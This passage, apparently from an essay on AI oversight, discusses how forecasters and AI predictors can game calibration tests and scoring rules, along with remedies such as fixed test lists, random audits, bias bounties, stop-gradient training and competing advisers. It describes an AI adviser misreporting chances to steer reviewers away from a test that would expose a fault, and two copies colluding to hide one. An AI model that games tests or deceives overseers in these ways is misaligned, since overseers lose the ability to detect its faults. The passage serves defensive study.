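This shows that some tests cannot be gamed by a forecaster with realistic resources, but the tests overseers normally use may not be among them. Bob's two-forecast method needs only a few additions and a random number for each patient. Fortnow and Vohra also prove that for any limit on a forecaster's running time, there is a test that takes moderately longer to run and that the forecaster will fail on some sequence. In the 2011 survey, Foster and Vohra recommend scepticism when a forecaster passes a simple test but is vastly more complicated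 than the test.

### Comparing two experts

Alice can test Bob better if she can compare him with someone else. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Feinberg and Stewart (2008), called cross-calibration, which checks each expert's calibration separately for each combination of the experts' forecasts. Suppose one program forecasts the true recovery rates for the hospital's two groups, 0.7 and 0.3, and another forecasts 0.5 for everyone. Among patients for whom the first program forecasts 0.7 and the second forecasts 0.5, 70% recover, so the second program fails. Comparing the programs tests the second one on each group separately, which the reviewers had no reason to do based on its constant forecasts.

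Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) use a test that Foster and Vohra interpret as a likelihood ratio. Alice can divide the probability that one theory gave to the actual outcomes by the probability that the other gave. If the first theory is true, the chance that the second's probability is ever at least 20 times the first's is at most 1/20, however its author chose the second theory. With 200 patients, the program that forecasts 0.7 and 0.3 has about a 99% chance of beating the constant program by a factor of 20 or more.

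Bob's trick of excluding one record at random also fails under this rule, because it improves on the benchmark by a factor of only 1,024/1,023. If Alice requires a factor of 20 and the benchmark is true, no mixture gives Bob more than a 5% chance of passing. But someone who correctly announced the benchmark would fail too, so Sandroni's theorem doesn't apply, since it requires a test to pass anyone who announces the truth, whatever the truth is.

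These comparisons rely on at least one of the experts being informed. The survey describes a 2009 result by Olszewski and Sandroni showing that if neither is, they can independently produce false forecasts that still pass. If Bob knows both his rival's method and how Alice will compare them, he again faces a known test, and he could copy an informed rival. *On comparison of experts* (2017) therefore allows an inconclusive verdict, but requires that the test never rank an expert who has the correct model below the other.

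### What a pass against a fixed class still means

Exogenous tests seldom prove that a predictor knows anything beyond what the tests check. But a pass against a fixed class C always supports the claim that the average error over these patients was at most e on every test in C, whether the forecasts came from medical knowledge or from an algorithm that balances its errors. Olszewski and Sandroni observe that strategic forecasts may stay far from the truth but have the properties that the test checks. Even if Bob is bluffing, his forecasts have to match the outcomes in every group on Alice's list to pass.

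With an endogenous class, a pass means only that the errors were small on the tests in B(f), so two programs can both pass without sharing the same properties, and only an exogenous class gives every pass the same meaning. Building B(f) and then applying it to f is still one fixed test in the economists' sense, because they let Alice's verdict depend on Bob's theory. Their theorems therefore apply to this procedure under the same conditions as to any other test, so an ignorant forecaster may be able to pass whether the class is exogenous or endogenous.

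That meaning can matter more to a hospital than proof that the predictor knows something. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* criticises the testing literature for not saying how anyone benefits from learning whether an expert is informed. Foster and Vohra likewise suggest looking at the payoffs from acting on forecasts. In earlier work on games, they showed that if players act on calibrated forecasts of one another's moves, their long-run play approaches a correlated equilibrium, where no player would gain by consistently replacing one move with another.

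For a class of tests, we can calculate the benefit directly. Suppose the hospital can reserve a rehabilitation place for a patient at a cost of 0.4, and the place is worth 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Reserving it doesn't affect recovery. The hospital reserves a place whenever p is at least 0.4. Let c equal 1 for those patients and 0 for everyone else, and let g equal 1 for the patients a rival rule would choose and 0 for everyone else. Judged by the program's forecasts, the hospital's rule is at least as good as the rival. The argument Kim and Perdomo use for their recommended rules therefore applies here. If the program passes the tests c and g at tolerance e, acting on its forecasts is at most 2e worse than following the rival rule, even if the program contains no medical knowledge.

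If the rival rule reserves places only for the first group, where 70% recover, it earns 0.5 × (0.7 - 0.4) = 0.15 per patient. A program that passes both tests at a tolerance of 0.02 must earn the hospital at least 0.11 per patient. But if the reviewers build the group test only when a program's forecasts distinguish the groups, they never apply it to the program that forecasts 0.5 for everyone. The hospital then reserves a place for every patient and earns only 0.10 per patient, yet the program passes with a measured error of 0.

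## How can overseers keep tests independent of the predictor?

The simplest remedy is to write down the tests before anyone installs the predictor. If the hospital's reviewers had done this with the group tests, that program would have failed with an error of 0.1, and the hospital could have compared it fairly with any rival. Overseers can also choose cases at random, get tests from outsiders, or change what they reward.

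### Fixing the tests first

Overseers can keep tests independent of a program by writing them before it exists, when it can't advise the reviewers, write tests for them, shape their records or suggest which groups to compare. Such tests are exogenous, so guarantees that need a list of tests in advance, such as Perdomo's, can apply to them. The tests should also predate related programs, such as earlier versions. If last year's version helped to write the tests, and this year's version uses the same fields of the patient file, the tests may miss whatever both versions ignore.

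The main drawback is that a fixed list of tests goes out of date. Suppose that in January the reviewers settle on the constant test and one test for each ward, with a tolerance of 0.02. By autumn, patients with a new infection make up 6% of the total, spread evenly over the wards. The program's forecasts are 0.5 too high for these patients and 0.02 too low for everyone else. The constant test shows an error of 0.94 × 0.02 - 0.06 × 0.5, or about -0.011, and each ward's test shows an error closer to zero, so the program passes. It would fail a test for the new infection, with an error of -0.03, but nobody could have listed that test in January.

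The reviewers could instead set a rule in advance for adding tests, such as one new test for every diagnosis that reaches 2% of admissions. The class of tests then changes with the hospital's patients but not with the program, provided the program doesn't affect who comes to the hospital. If low forecasts drive some families elsewhere, the program might keep a diagnosis below 2%, and the class would again depend on the program. The rule also misses any hazard that the hospital doesn't already record as a category.

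Reviewers who also want to follow hunches can keep two lists of tests: a fixed list for comparing programs, and a second list that they use only to find faults. They can add tests to the second list in response to anything they notice. A failure on that list is as real as any other, but a pass is weak evidence because a different program might have faced different tests.

### Drawing cases and tests by lot

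Reviewers don't have to foresee the hazard if they choose test cases at random. After the program has issued its forecasts, they randomly select a share r of all cases and make sure they learn those outcomes. The program can't influence the selection, and it can't give the selected patients special forecasts because its forecasts are already fixed.

This takes many patients when the group is small. If about half of a group's patients recover, a single error y - p has a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the average over n patients has a standard error of 0.5/√n. For a bias of 0.1 to equal two standard errors, n must be 100. If the group makes up 5% of patients and r is 2%, only one patient in a thousand is both in the group and in the draw, so the hospital needs 100,000 patients. In general, the hospital needs about 1/(b²sr) patients to detect a bias b in a group with share s.

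| Bias | Group's share of patients | Share drawn | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 10% | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 2% | 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 2% | 400,000 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 2% | 500,000 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because if the true bias equals two standard errors, the estimate will fall below two standard errors about half the time by chance. To detect the bias four times out of five, the hospital needs about twice as many patients.

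It can save effort by drawing more heavily from groups that worry it, as long as it corrects for the unequal chances. The standard correction is inverse-probability weighting. Let d be 1 if the reviewers learn a patient's outcome and 0 if they don't, and let r(x) be the chance that they learn it for a patient with file x. Then

E[(d/r(x)) · c(x, p)(y - p)] = E[c(x, p)(y - p)].

This holds because the lottery ignores the outcome. Among patients with file x, d averages r(x), so the two cancel.

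The hospital in the earlier example operates only on patients with a forecast of at least 0.5. A tenth of its patients have a forecast of 0.2, although 60% of them would recover after the operation. Now imagine that the hospital also operates on a random 2% of that tenth. Out of 100,000 patients, 10,000 have a forecast of 0.2, 200 of these get the operation, and about 120 recover. Their errors add up to 120 × 0.8 - 80 × 0.2 = 80. Each of the 200 counts 50 times, because one in 50 was chosen. This brings the total to 4,000, or 0.04 for each of the 100,000 patients, which is the true error on this test. Without the weights, the error would appear to be less than 0.001.

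This again needs the overlap assumption that r(x) is above zero for every kind of patient. If surgeons exempt the frailest patients from the lottery, those patients have no outcomes to weight, and the estimate leaves them out. A tiny chance is not much better, because the estimate then depends on very few patients. At 1 in 10,000, the hospital would operate on about one patient from that tenth, who would count 10,000 times. The estimated error would be 0.08 if that patient recovered and -0.02 otherwise.

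The reviewers also need to know the chances. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove that the same weights can correct the scores of forecasts that influence decisions, a method they credit to Chen and colleagues (2011). The scorer must know the chance of each decision or have an unbiased estimator of it, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether such an estimator exists. A lottery meets this requirement because the reviewers set the chances themselves.

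The main objection is that the lottery can harm the people in it. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that decision makers often can't commit to taking bad enough actions at random. If the program's prediction of 0.2 had been right, 160 of those 200 operations would have failed. A lottery is easier to defend when it only decides which patients a nurse phones after discharge.

Reviewers can also draw tests at random. Suppose the patient file has 40 yes-or-no fields. Any two fields divide the patients into four groups, so all the pairs define 3,120 groups, and choosing the fields is the only step that takes judgement. If the reviewers test 100 of these groups at random and the program passes every time, they can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than about 3% of the list. That helps them estimate how much the program's advice has left out, but the program could still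 fail on up to 90 or so groups. And if the program wrote the list, random draws can't test the groups it omitted.

### Asking outsiders

Outsiders may think of groups that no one has listed. In the bias bounties of Globus-Harris and colleagues, anyone can submit a group and a better model for it. The organisers adopt the model for that group if it lowers the overall error enough on records they have held back.

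For the program that forecasts 0.5 for everyone, an outsider could submit the first group with a forecast of 0.7. The squared error in that group falls from 0.25 to 0.21, and since the group is half the patients, the overall error falls by 0.02. A second submission, with 0.3 for the other group, lowers it by another 0.02.

After each change, the organisers also check every group they accepted earlier. If a previous version did noticeably better on one of those groups, they send the group back to that version and check again. This matters when groups overlap. A model for surgical patients may be better for them overall but worse for those over 70, and without the check it could undo an earlier improvement for that older group.

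The organisers can limit the total bill in advance by paying in proportion to the improvement. At £1,000 for each 0.001 of squared error, the two submissions above would earn £20,000 each. Because the program starts with an error of 0.25, any series of submissions could earn at most £250,000 in total, unless the improvement is measured wrongly.

*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, a 2025 survey, describes the argument that companies running their own bounties may have a conflict of interest, and that they have little incentive to use what they learn. It also reports proposals for community ownership of bounties.

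The held-back records are another weakness. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that a model can appear to do well on every group only because nobody sampled representative members of one of them. If the program decides whose outcomes the hospital records, outsiders get the same incomplete records as the reviewers. Outsiders also usually study the current program before deciding where to look, so its distinctions can influence them too. A bounty mainly prevents the program from advising on tests or writing them.

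Even that assumes the outsiders don't get their ideas from the program or a related one. Suppose twenty people enter, and each has a 10% chance of thinking of patients who live alone. If they work independently, the chance that at least one does is 88%. If all twenty ask the same AI assistant and it gives them the same list, the chance is 10%. If five work independently and fifteen use the assistant's list, the chance is 47%. These figures are invented, and real assistants vary their answers. But in the translation study by Xu and colleagues, each model's texts resembled one another even though the instructions asked for variety.

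Shared tools make it more likely that all entrants miss the same group, but accepted submissions are no less valid, since the organisers check them against outcomes. Organisers could ask entrants which tools they used and reserve part of the prize money for people whose ideas don't come from those tools, such as nurses or patients' families.

### Scoring rules that reward influence

Overseers can also try to remove the reward for influence. A strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score (minus the squared error), gives the highest expected score only to the honest forecast, provided that forecasts don't affect outcomes. When they do, the rule may stop rewarding honesty, as with the oracle discussed earlier.

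An honest forecast of a 90% chance has an expected Brier score of -0.09, while an honest forecast of a 50% chance scores -0.25. A forecaster who can influence events therefore gains by making them more predictable. If g(p) is the chance of recovery once people have heard the forecast p, and g'(p) is how fast that chance changes with the forecast, then raising p slightly changes the expected score at a rate of

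2(g(p) - p) + (2p - 1)g'(p).

At an honest forecast, the first term is zero, but the second is nonzero unless the forecast is 0.5 or small changes to it don't affect the outcome. In the earlier example, where each 0.1 added to the first group's forecast raises its recovery rate by 0.02, the honest forecast is 0.75. The second term is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so a slightly higher forecast scores better. The best-scoring forecast is 0.83, but only 77% of the group then recover.

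Other proper rules have the same problem. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where the only honest forecast doesn't get the best score. If the way people respond is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, an honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 almost never gets the best score. They also simulated about 950 random response patterns with five possible outcomes and found that the best-scoring forecast was, on average, a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it led to.

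With only two outcomes, a special scoring rule can make the misreporting as small as one likes, but it makes the stakes extremely uneven across forecasts. If forecasts can move the chance of an outcome at most one for one, and the error must stay within 0.01, the rule makes accuracy near a forecast of 2/3 about 130,000 times as important as accuracy near 1/2. Every rule with such a guarantee provably has stakes that grow exponentially in this way. With three outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

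Audits reduce the problem too. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds a penalty that grows with the gap between the forecast and the chance the event would have had without any influence. Suppose that chance is 0.7, and announcing a forecast moves it a fifth of the way towards the forecast. Under the Brier score, the forecaster does best by announcing 0.767 with no penalty, 0.725 with a penalty equal to the squared gap, and 0.704 with a penalty ten times as large. To get exactly 0.7, the overseers have to stop rewarding accuracy and give a fixed reward minus the penalty. Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

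These papers are about influence on outcomes, and their results apply only partly to tests. A proper score averaged over all patients does not depend on the test class, so under the Brier score the program that forecasts 0.5 for everyone scores 0.25 and loses to the accurate one, which scores 0.21. A predictor gains from influencing tests only when its reward depends on them. But the Brier score also rewards exaggeration wherever forecasts affect outcomes. Chan's fixed fee has the opposite weakness, because it assumes that a given misreport always carries the same expected penalty. If the predictor can influence what the overseers audit, it can do as well by avoiding an audit as by passing one.

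Boeken and colleagues offer another way to take the reward for predictability out of a score. They subtract the part of the squared error that even an honest forecaster would have, which leaves only the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome rate. For n patients with the same forecast p, of whom a share m recover, their estimate of this is

(m - p)² - m(1 - m)/(n - 1).

The last term corrects for chance. For the first group, the expected value is 0 at the honest forecast of 0.75 and about 0.004 at 0.83, so exaggerating no longer helps. However, someone has to decide which patients to compare. If the reviewers pool everyone with the same forecast, the program that gives everyone 0.5 also has an expected value of 0. They need to compute the gap separately for each group, so they still have to choose a test class.

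### Training that ignores its own influence

Much ordinary training already leaves out the reward for influence. After each patient, the procedure compares the forecast with the outcome and adjusts the forecast as though the outcome did not depend on it. This keeps the first term of the formula above and drops the second. Programmers use the term "stop-gradient" for an instruction to ignore part of a slope.

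Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that, under mild conditions, such training can settle only on honest forecasts. For the first group, it would settle on 0.75 instead of 0.83.

There may be several honest forecasts, though. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's forecast p of a bank run leads to a run with probability p - 1.5(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9), so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest. The formula implies that gradual training will settle at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above. The training neither favours nor avoids the forecast that makes a bank run likely.

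A developer can easily bring the reward for influence back. Treutlein and Hudson warn that a search over training settings that selects for the best total score would favor methods that exploit influence. The population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' experiments worked in much the same way. Hudson lists another route, in which a system could learn to compare possible forecasts by their expected scores.

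It is also unclear whether training on old data keeps a system from learning to influence outcomes. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that it might, because a system gains nothing by trying to influence outcomes that are already in the past. In a later paper, Hudson warns that such a system might still try after deployment, once it has learned that its forecasts matter.

The idea extends to tests, though neither work discusses them. A program that trains against a fixed test class isn't rewarded for changing which tests exist. For example, a program that forecasts 0.6 and 0.4 faces the group tests and moves towards 0.7 and 0.3. Training gives it no signal that forecasting 0.5 for everyone would make those tests disappear. But a program that starts at 0.5 faces only the constant test, which detects no error, so it stays at 0.5.

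### Competing advisers

People can sometimes separate a forecast from its influence by forecasting the outcome under each possible response, as Kim and Perdomo do. Everyone on the special ward recovers and nobody else does. No single forecast for a patient could be right, because the forecast decided who went there. But a program that forecasts certain recovery on the ward and no chance of recovery elsewhere is always right. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know just which things affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the forecast has no further influence on the outcome once the response is known.

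Forecasts of this kind can still steer the choice of response. Suppose the reviewers can run only one of two tests this quarter. They ask an AI adviser how likely each is to expose a fault, and will run the one with the higher forecast. The true chances are 50% for test A and 25% for test B. An honest adviser can expect a Brier score of -0.25, because the reviewers will run A. An adviser that claims 20% for A gets them to run B and can expect a better score, about -0.19. The reviewers never run test A, so they don't find out that its forecast was wrong. The numbers come from an example by Othman and Sandholm (2010) about decisions in general, and they apply equally to a research agenda.

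Hudson removes this incentive by scoring two or more advisers against each other. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others. An easier test raises everyone's score equally, so no adviser gains from steering the reviewers towards it. The reviewers take the most favourable forecast for each test, then run the test with the highest of these forecasts.

If both advisers are honest, the reviewers run test A and each adviser gets 0. If one claims 20% for A while the other stays honest, the reviewers still run A. The first adviser's expected Brier score is then -0.34, and subtracting the other's -0.25 leaves -0.09. If both claim 20%, the reviewers run B and each gets 0, but either could gain 0.09 by telling the truth about A. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker picks the best action and all advisers forecast it honestly. The advisers have less reason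 to be accurate about actions nobody takes. Hudson also trained models in a toy environment, where this kind of competition improved both forecasts and decisions and could remove steering that a model had already learned.

The theorem assumes that all the advisers know the true chances. If the second adviser knows nothing and always forecasts 50%, its Brier score is -0.25 whichever test the reviewers run. The first adviser would then gain about 0.06 by steering the reviewers to test B, which restores its incentive to steer. Two copies of one model would have the same knowledge, but they might also cooperate. If both preferred to hide a fault, they could both lie about test A and still get 0 each, the same as for honesty.

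Hudson's theorem covers advice on which test to run if we treat each test as an action and finding a fault as the outcome. Applying the theorem this way is an inference, not one of Hudson's results. It assumes that the reviewers already have a list of tests, so it doesn't protect against an adviser that leaves a test off the list or writes a weak one.

Alternatively, reviewers could pay the adviser whenever the test they run exposes a fault, as in a bounty. Test A is then worth 0.5 to the adviser and test B only 0.25. Boeken and colleagues describe the general version, in which the forecaster receives whatever the decision maker gains. Hudson objects that people often can't specify their gains well enough. Reviewers would have to decide how much each fault matters, or the adviser might direct them to many trivial ones. And if the adviser is the program under test, the payment has to be worth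 more to it than passing.

None of these incentives affects unintended influence. A program might forecast 0.5 for everyone because its developer had few records. Reviewers who look for groups with unusual forecasts will find none, so under any scoring rule they will skip the group tests and miss the program's error of 0.1.
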